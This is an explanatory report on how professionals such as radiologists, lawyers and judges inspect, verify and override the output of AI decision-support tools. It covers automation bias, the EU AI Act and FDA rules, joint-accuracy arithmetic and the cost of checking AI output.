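# Human oversight of AI systems that assist experts: how professionals check, verify and override AI output

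## What it means for a professional to oversee AI advice

Human oversight of AI advice means that a professional checks an AI system's output before acting on it and has the power to override it. For example, a radiologist in an emergency department may have to decide whether a CT scan of a patient's head shows fresh bleeding after a fall. An AI tool has already analysed the scan, highlighted a suspect region and given a score for the probability of a haemorrhage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting as an example and lists its risks: missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary medical interventions.

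The radiologist can inspect, verify or override the output, and these acts are easy to confuse. Inspecting the output means looking at it, as when she opens the highlighted slice and reads the score. Verifying it means using evidence from outside the tool to establish whether it is right. She scrolls through the rest of the scan, compares it with an older one, and considers whether the bright spot might be calcium, which can look much like fresh blood on CT. Overriding the output means rejecting or replacing it, here by writing a report that contradicts it. A log showing that she opened the image is evidence only of inspection. If the alert has already called in the surgical team, an override may come too late to change much.

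An AI system that assists experts is a form of decision support, which gives advice or a draft to a professional who decides what to do with it. To review an output is to inspect it before it takes effect, whether or not the professional then verifies it. The person who reviews single outputs is rarely the only one overseeing the system. In the hospital that Gaube and colleagues describe, a senior radiologist also audits diagnoses after the fact, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. Those two can see patterns across hundreds of scans, but only the radiologist who reviews the output can stop a wrong reading from reaching the patient.

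### How reliance goes wrong

Professionals overrely on AI when they accept a wrong output and underrely on it when they reject a correct one. Identifying either error requires knowing the correct answer. Automation bias concerns how professionals work, and is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. A radiologist who searches the whole scan, weighs what she finds and wrongly agrees with the tool has overrelied on it without showing automation bias. If she instead signs off a correct reading without checking it, she has shown the bias, though it did no harm this time. Good outcomes are therefore weak evidence that professionals are checking carefully.

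The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can produce, in guidance transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). An error of commission is following incorrect advice, as when the tool marks a calcium deposit as blood and the radiologist reports a bleed. An error of omission is failing to act because no prompt came, as when the tool raises no flag and the radiologist passes over a thin rim of blood that she might have noticed on her own. Omissions are awkward for anyone who designs a review process, because reviewers who look only at flags cannot find what the tool failed to flag.

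Anchoring is a related but separate effect, in which a first answer pulls later judgment toward it. A radiologist who has seen a score of 90% for a bleed may examine the scan thoroughly and still lean more toward diagnosing a bleed than she would have without the score. Anchoring can therefore occur even when someone has looked for evidence, and a colleague's note could have the same effect as the score.

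Underreliance gets less attention than overreliance. A radiologist who is sceptical of the tool may dismiss a true bleed as calcium, which leaves the patient no better off than if the tool had missed it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias can lead reviewers to overcorrect and discount AI output in general. The extra errors harm both the organisation using the system and the people whose cases it decides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this harm because they preferred some human error to a shift of decision-making power towards machines. That preference is defensible, but a hospital that shares it should be aware of the errors it is accepting.

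### The problem before AI

Psychologists encountered these difficulties long before machine learning, in cockpits, power stations and chemical plants where automation took over routine control and people monitored it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in work on automated decision aids that drew heavily on aviation.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" is the classic account of overseeing an automated system, and Gaube and colleagues count it among the earlier research on the questions now facing AI oversight. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, described designers who regard the operator as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator is left to do the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, monitor the automatic system, and take over when it fails. People are bad at this monitoring,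 and vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Taking over is also hard, because an operator who seldom runs the plant by hand loses the skill to do it and the feel for what state the plant is in.

She makes a further point that applies directly to expert advice. If the designers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, or weighs more variables than a person can follow, the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and he must do so with the same judgment that the designers thought inadequate.

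This applies only partly to a radiologist. A plant operator watches one continuous process, often with nothing to do, while a radiologist decides case after case and has trained to do the entire task unaided, so she has a real chance of verifying the output. But if the tool is usually right, she will spend most of her day confirming correct readings, and the occasional wrong one will look like the rest. Bainbridge's final point also applies more strongly as AI systems improve, because the reviewer's own judgment becomes a weaker standard for testing them.

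### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum, Markus Langer and colleagues asked what an overseer must have for the role to be more than nominal, and proposed an answer in a 2024 paper, "On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight". Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, list the conditions as epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Applied to the head scan, they look like this:

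| Condition | What the radiologist needs | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of the case and of the tool's limits | She sees a score but cannot open the patient's earlier scans |
| Causal power | The ability to change what happens to the patient | Treatment follows the alert before she has reported |
| Self-control | Command of her own attention and decisions | She is at the end of a night shift with a growing queue |
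| Fitting intentions | The aim of catching errors that could cause harm | She signs in order to clear the list |

Sterz and colleagues add a claim from moral philosophy that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A well-meaning radiologist with forty seconds per scan does not have time to learn what she needs to know, so she is not effective. Since her intentions are fitting, on this account she is not morally responsible for a bleed she misses, regardless of the hospital's rules on signatures. Legal liability is a separate question. Gaube and colleagues describe the same arrangement as an illusion of control, in which people hold the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it.

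The conditions set no thresholds. Power has to be "sufficient" and access "suitable", and an organisation must work out for itself how much is enough. The conditions also describe the overseer, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A radiologist can satisfy all four conditions and still miss a bleed. The conditions are probably most useful for finding out why a review process fails, but an organisation has to count errors to show that one works.

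### What EU law requires

Parts of this list now appear in legislation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems and obliges the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The provider must deliver the system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

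- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, which the article labels automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, for instance with a stop button.

Most of these items concern the overseer's knowledge and power. Article 26(2) of the Act deals with the overseer's position and binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that hospitals must therefore assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues that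 the overseer may be the employee who uses the system at work or an outside party.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly sets out what overseers must be able to do, such as override the system's output. It does not specify how often they must verify output or what share of errors they must catch. Its one firm rule on verification applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This does not apply where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

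Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, who know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They object that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, even though it arises among the deployer's staff, whose workload, training and tiredness the provider does not control. A provider might also treat a warning notice as enough to meet the duty. They argue that the article should be read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, which seems more sensible given how many of the causes lie outside anyone's awareness. Even then, enforcement would be difficult, because a single decision cannot establish that bias occurred, and for many decisions nobody can say what the unbiased answer would have been.

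None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to start for high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, a date that some guidance for hospitals still gives. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices such as the CT tool. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it generally comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly.

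The rules for medical devices could still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those areas, including Article 14. Detailed technical guidance is also unfinished. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

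### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can check it. The FDA explains how it currently interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026. That guidance replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) records that the earlier version had replaced guidance from 2022.

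Software must meet four criteria to stay outside the FDA's medical device rules. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. For this last criterion, the FDA recommends, in the text Innolitics transcribed, that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing or corrupted values.

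Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the FDA's criterion on independent review because the agency considers a clinician unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the FDA used to handle urgency mainly under the third criterion and now considers it, along with the level of automation, when deciding whether independent review is possible.

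This question does not arise for the head-scan tool, because analysing an image is enough to make it a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that uses accepted sources to draft a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's own findings, for her to revise and finalise. But if the same software also analyses the image, it comes under full FDA oversight.

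The criterion is whether clinicians can follow the basis of the software's recommendation. A developer may need to run usability tests to show that they can, but the criterion does not depend on whether busy clinicians actually do. That basis may also be too general to settle a particular case. A doctor can learn from a description of the training data and validation results how often a system errs on patients like hers, but she needs evidence about this patient to judge whether it has erred here.

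An organisation setting up review must therefore first decide what the checking should achieve, then find out whether its experts can check the output at all and how much time and effort that would take. It can then choose what to show reviewers, when to show it and which cases to send them, based on what they tend to miss. It needs separate arrangements for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little instruction between them. Finally, it must give reviewers the time and authority to override the AI, and test whether they catch errors.

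## Deciding when review counts as a success

An organisation can judge review by either of two standards. Under the AI-alone standard, review succeeds if the final decisions are more accurate than the AI's unchecked outputs. Under the unaided standard, it succeeds if professionals who use the AI do at least as well as they would without it.

A setup can meet one standard and fail the other. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. In one study, radiologists classifying knee lesions on MRI scans were right 76% of the time on their own and 77% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 80% of the time. The radiologists narrowly met the unaided standard, but a hospital would have got more correct diagnoses by accepting every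 AI answer without review.

When the AI is weak, people who review its advice can outperform it without improving on their own unaided work. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, using items chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw the AI's advice without explanations scored 53.9%, above the AI's 50% but slightly below the 55.5% they had scored before seeing the advice. That drop could be due to chance.

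Which standard matters more depends on what the organisation would do without review. If it could lawfully and safely let the AI decide, reviewers must be more accurate than the AI to justify their time on grounds of accuracy. If a professional must decide anyway, the relevant comparison is with that professional working without the tool. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, accept the comparison with unaided people where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. They reserve the word "synergy" for a combination that outperforms both the person and the AI. Even an organisation that must keep a human decision-maker should probably measure the AI's accuracy on its own, because otherwise it cannot tell how much correct advice its staff are rejecting.

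### Working out joint accuracy

Joint accuracy is the accuracy of the final decisions that the reviewer and the AI reach together. It depends on the AI's accuracy, *a*, and on two rates that describe the reviewer. Her false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct AI outputs that she replaces with wrong ones. Her catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong AI outputs that she corrects.

A final decision can be right because the AI was right and the reviewer did not spoil its output, which happens in *a*(1 − *f*) of all cases. It can also be right because the AI was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in (1 − *a*)*c* of cases. Adding these gives:

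joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review beats the AI alone if this total exceeds *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves the condition (1 − *a*)*c* > *af*, which means that the reviewer removes more errors than she adds. Rearranged, the condition is:

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that an AI output is correct, and it climbs steeply as the AI improves.

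Suppose the head-scan tool is right on 90% of scans, so 1,000 scans contain 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones. A radiologist with a catch rate of 40% removes 40 errors. If she also rejects 5% of the right outputs, she adds 45 errors, and joint accuracy is 0.895, lower than the tool's 0.90 without review. If she rejects only 3% of the right outputs, she adds 27 errors, and joint accuracy rises to 0.913. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, her catch rate must be more than 49 times her false rejection rate for review to improve accuracy. At the same 40% catch rate, she would fix 8 of the 20 wrong outputs per 1,000, so review would improve accuracy only if she rejected no more than 7 of the 980 right ones.

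A 40% catch rate is realistic for an experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them.

The counts that Campagner and colleagues published for each study are detailed enough to work out both sides of the condition. Four of the seven studies look like this:

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians unaided | Clinicians with AI | *c* / *f* achieved | *c* / *f* needed to beat the AI |
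|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 76% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| ECG reading | 70% | 59% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Spinal X-ray | 78% | 79% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 73% | 77% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

The endoscopists caught 42% of the AI's errors and changed 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. These rates are almost the same as those of the radiologist who made a 90% accurate tool worse, but the endoscopists improved on their AI because it was right only 73% of the time. A review process that works today can therefore start to do harm after a software update makes the AI more accurate, even if the reviewers don't change. The knee radiologists caught 66% of the AI's errors, but they lost the benefit by making a fifth of its right answers wrong.

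*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works through the same relationship for yes-or-no decisions. It shows that a reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones never improves on an AI that does better than chance. She overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so *c* equals *f* and their ratio is 1. If the AI is 70% accurate and she overrides 30% of its outputs at random, joint accuracy falls to 58%.

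They also derive a limit on how often a reviewer can usefully override the AI. Even if she catches every AI error, she loses that gain once she has changed an equal number of correct outputs to wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, a reviewer who overrides more than 2(1 − *a*) of outputs therefore leaves decisions less accurate than the AI's own. The limit is 20% for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 4% for one that is right 98% of the time. An organisation can use its override log and an estimate of the AI's accuracy to check whether reviewers exceed the limit, without working out which overrides were correct. Staying under the limit does not prove success, since a reviewer who never overrides also stays under it.

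### When some errors cost more than others

Counting errors treats a false alarm and a missed bleed as equally bad. We can weight them by defining *r* as the harm done by rejecting a correct output divided by the harm prevented by catching a wrong one. Review then does more good than harm if *c* / *f* exceeds *r* × *a* / (1 − *a*). If the errors the radiologist catches are on average three times as serious as the ones she adds, *r* is one third, and the *c* / *f* she needs with a 90% accurate tool drops from 9 to 3. Her 40% catch rate and 5% false rejection rate give a ratio of 8, so her review does more good than harm, although it looked harmful when all errors counted equally.

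Weighting errors by harm can also turn an apparent success into a failure. In the version where she fixes 40 errors per 1,000 scans and adds 27, suppose the hospital counts a missed bleed as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If she fixes 38 false alarms and 2 missed bleeds, she prevents 38 + 40 = 78 units of harm. If she adds 22 false alarms and dismisses 5 real bleeds as calcium, she causes 22 + 100 = 122 units, so her review leaves patients worse off overall even though it raises accuracy.

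Somebody has to choose the weights, preferably before seeing the results. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice on cases that general physicians had referred to specialists. They weighted mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of AI systems stayed stable at nearby values. A hospital could use the same method, but its weights would need to reflect which harms its own clinicians and patients consider worse.

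### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Two groups of reviewers can behave in opposite ways and still have the same joint accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and two changes to the system, each of which brings joint accuracy to 60%. After the first change, reviewers accept only 30% of outputs. They correct every AI error but also override more than half of the right answers. After the second, they accept 90% of outputs and override only right answers, so they correct none of the AI's errors. A manager who saw only the 60% figure could not tell whether to encourage more overriding or less.

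Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate these behaviours. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each.

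In their hotel-review experiment, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points after participants saw the plain advice, because the gains and losses from following it roughly cancelled out. Relative AI reliance was only 29.6%, so participants rejected about seven in ten of the corrections they needed. Relative self-reliance was 71.9%, so they also gave up more than a quarter of the right answers that the AI contradicted.

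Both measures need a record of the person's first answer. Without one, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who accepted a correct output changed her mind or agreed all along. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real workflows contain no independent first decision, and that asking for one may anchor people to it. There is also little to compare a professional's score with. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured this kind of reliance. It found no consensus on how to measure it, and 20 of the studies had tested novices.

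### Errors that the person and the AI share

Neither reliance measure covers cases where the person and the AI were both wrong at first, and these cases can keep the catch rate low no matter how independent-minded the reviewers are. In the ECG study, clinicians who started with the right answer kept it in 71 of the 83 cases where the AI contradicted them, a relative self-reliance of 86%. When both started wrong, the clinicians reached the right answer in 1 of 169 cases. These 169 cases made up two thirds of the AI's errors, so the clinicians' overall catch rate was only 29%.

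If the AI's errors had been unrelated to the clinicians' own, the clinicians would have misread about 41% of the ECGs that the AI got wrong, the same share as they misread overall. If they had still relied on the AI in the same way, their catch rate would have been about 51%. Joint accuracy would have risen only from 66% to roughly 68.5%, still below the AI's 70%, because the clinicians also kept a wrong first answer in 102 of the 173 cases where the AI offered the right one.

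Overlap like this is common, since some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Amoei and colleagues also cite evidence from mammography that lesions radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI too.

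The order of work can create further overlap, so a second opinion formed after seeing the first is a poor test of it. In the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, either GPT-4 or the physician answered first. According to Amoei and colleagues, a later analysis of 58 cases found that the model gave all of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first.

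Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital measure how often clinicians and the model get the same cases wrong before it adopts a tool. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases unaided, the model diagnoses the same cases from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 0.71%. Clinicians working alone are also wrong on 15 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, so they could catch at most about 80% of its mistakes unless working with the model helps them see something new.

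They recommend a stricter limit on shared errors where the harm would be serious, but showing that the limit is met takes many cases. Suppose a hospital requires evidence that shared errors are less than 1.2 times as common as chance would produce. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and a model with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Most hospitals could use such an audit to detect heavy overlap but not to prove independence.

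More capable AI may not make it easier for a human-AI team to outperform both its members. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on how correlated the members' errors can be before this becomes impossible, and the limit tightens as the members become more accurate. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models do not naturally meet similar conditions on real forecasting questions, and that prompting them to err differently from people had limited effect.

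### What the experiments have found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Whether the typical combination counts as a success therefore depends on which comparison is used. When AI alone outperformed people alone, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI, but when people alone outperformed AI alone, it did 0.46 better than the people.

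Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with one team's experiments, which used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on each task. People classified 55% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. The clinical studies fit this pattern. Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and the AI alone in three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI.

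Most of those early experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built an automated meta-analysis in which AI agents find and screen studies of generative AI and extract their data. As of October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, then, the earlier pattern also holds for generative AI. However, only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so more than nine tenths of this evidence can't show whether people with AI meet the AI-alone standard. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

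The best-known medical example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult cases with either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

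The estimated benefit to physicians was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The trial also did not test why physicians did not share the model's advantage. They may have prompted the model badly, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

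Later trials found more benefit from AI assistance. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on open-ended questions about patient care, and those with GPT-4 outscored those without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration also improved physicians' diagnoses. But in summarising both trials, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone.

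The NOHARM study repeated the comparison with a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues gave each of 101 US physicians six cases: two without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat and two with any resource they liked. The physicians wrote management plans, which an automated grader scored against specialists' ratings of what physicians should and should not do. They scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below leading models working alone.

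The transcripts suggest that underreliance was a large part of the problem. Physicians who used the chat exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had given them. If they had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians evidently knew things that the model did not. The researchers calculated this combined score afterwards, so it estimates the possible gain but doesn't prove that a real review process would achieve it. Free-text plans also let people combine two sets of ideas, whereas a radiologist who must report either a bleed or no bleed has to pick one.

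### Purposes other than accuracy

None of this settles whether a professional should stay in charge. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to argue for diagnosis without physician oversight. Clinicians had selected and summarised the cases, so the model's score of 92% depended on that work, and the trial did not test whether the model could interview a patient or collect the relevant facts.

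Review can also serve accountability. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology magazine article, explains that people expect a human decision-maker to be able to explain a decision, reconsider it and answer for it if it goes wrong. These are good reasons to involve a doctor even if she doesn't improve accuracy. But the article warns that her presence can raise patients' trust without giving them any of these benefits, for example if she cannot explain the AI's output or has no authority to change it. An organisation that keeps review for accountability should test directly whether review provides it. It could ask reviewers to explain a sample of decisions to the people affected, and check whether justified complaints lead to changes.

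Some decisions have no known right answer, and the choice between defensible options depends on values. An elderly patient with a small bleed might reasonably choose surgery or careful observation, depending on the risks she is willing to take. A catch rate has no meaning for such decisions. The doctor's task is to find out what the patient wants and make sure the decision reflects it, and a hospital would have to judge the doctor on that.

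Unlike the earlier arguments, the argument from unusual cases is about accuracy. The psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema until he breaks his leg. Any observer would take the broken leg into account, but the formula would not. Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that medical AI is reliable on common presentations but fails on rare ones, so clinicians must supply the missing judgment. Their article is an opinion piece. Professionals can also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. In four of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right.

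An organisation can test this argument by calculating *a*, *f* and *c* separately for unusual cases. An AI that is right on 98% of all scans might be right on only 80% of scans from patients with previous brain surgery. For review to improve decisions on those patients, the reviewer's catch rate must be more than 4 times her false rejection rate, compared with 49 times for all scans. A radiologist who catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs would therefore improve decisions for that group, but would make decisions worse if she reviewed all scans at the same rates.

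## Working out whether an output can be checked, and at what cost

A reviewer can catch a high proportion of wrong outputs only if she has some way to tell them from right ones. An engineer can run AI-written code and see within seconds whether it fails, but a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend cannot find out that day whether it is true. The time and effort needed to check an output therefore vary enormously between tasks. An organisation needs a rough estimate of both for its own tasks before it designs a review process.

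### Four ways to check an output

| How to check | Professional example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run a test or a proof checker | An engineer runs AI-written payroll code against last year's payslips | The code fails on a case that nobody tested |
| Open a source | A lawyer reads the judgment that an AI-drafted brief cites | The draft omits a judgment that goes the other way |
| Repeat the expert judgment | A radiologist reads the whole head scan herself | She makes the same mistake as the tool |
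| No check possible at the time | A judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend | The prediction is wrong and nobody can tell |

Running a test is quick once somebody has written it, and opening a source usually takes minutes. Repeating the expert judgment takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so a hospital that wants radiologists to verify every reading should not expect the tool to save them much time.

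A single document often needs several kinds of check. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts the mistakes in AI-drafted legal work by the check that catches them. A free lookup tool exposes a case that does not exist. If the case is real, someone has to read it carefully to find out whether it supports the argument. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a judgment, shows whether a court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can spot a needless concession to the other side. The lookup takes seconds, while the search for needless concessions could take hours, so a firm should estimate the checking time separately for each kind of claim. A firm that marks a brief as "checked" after a clean lookup has established only that the cases exist.

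Some outputs cannot be checked until long after the decision. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant can add facts that the system lacked, but she cannot establish whether he will reoffend. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applicants with identical details who get the same AI prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. It makes little sense to call the bank's reliance on the AI right in one case and wrong in the other. Fok and Weld suggest judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to outperform the person, given what was known at the time. That requires records of past outcomes, which are often incomplete. For example, if the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Judgment calls, where several options are defensible, have no right answer even in hindsight.

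### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Developers often attach explanations to outputs in the hope that reviewers will catch more errors. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, a person must decide whether to believe an AI's answer that a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, she has to solve the maze herself, trust the AI blindly or ignore it. If the AI draws its route on the maze, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

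Many problems in computer science have the same gap between finding a solution and checking it. Colouring a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match can require a very long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once.

If the route drawn through the maze crosses a wall, the person knows that the explanation is wrong, but a valid route might still exist elsewhere. A small change to the task can also remove most of the benefit of a drawn route. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which one is nearest. They predict that a route to the AI's chosen exit would help little, because the person would still have to find the other two routes to compare them. Drawing the shortest route to each exit should help.

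Most explanations in use do little to help a person check the AI's answer. An AI that classifies a film review as positive might highlight the words "wowed" and "engaging", although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights show what influenced the AI, but the person must still read the entire review to know whether the answer is right. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right, and a person who notices the flaw may reject a correct output.

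On this account, whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached its answer matters little for a single decision, because reasoning constructed afterwards is as easy to check as reasoning the AI actually followed.

Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This fits the theory well, but it is not an independent test, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public.

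Reliable verification can make even a poor AI useful. In one example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always recognise its correct answers (a false rejection rate of zero), she accepts those and solves the rest herself, which gives a joint accuracy of 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82%.

### Why people skip checks

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats skipping a check as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from a right answer, often without realizing it. If the effort seems too great, they accept the AI's output.

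They tested this account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. With no explanation, participants accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. An explanation that highlighted the AI's route made no detectable difference to overreliance on easy or medium mazes, but reduced it on the hardest ones, which took the most effort to solve unaided.

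The form of the explanation also affected overreliance. Participants who got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw it highlighted, and about as many as those who got no explanation. In an exploratory test, the highlighted route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Participants never accepted a wrong suggestion in that version, though only 15 people saw it. In another experiment, overreliance fell when the bonus for each correct answer was raised from 1 cent to 50 cents.

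The participants were paid volunteers solving puzzles that needed no expertise, whereas professionals have reputations and licences to protect. Still, the results suggest that an organisation should try to make checks easier, or give reviewers more to lose from errors, before it blames staff for carelessness. They also suggest monitoring how long reviews take, because if a check needs 20 minutes and reviewers approve most outputs in two, they have probably decided that checking isn't worth the effort.

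### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft research memos. A lawyer takes 20 minutes to check one, and her time costs $150 an hour, so each check costs $50. She catches 60% of errors, and each error she misses costs $5,000.

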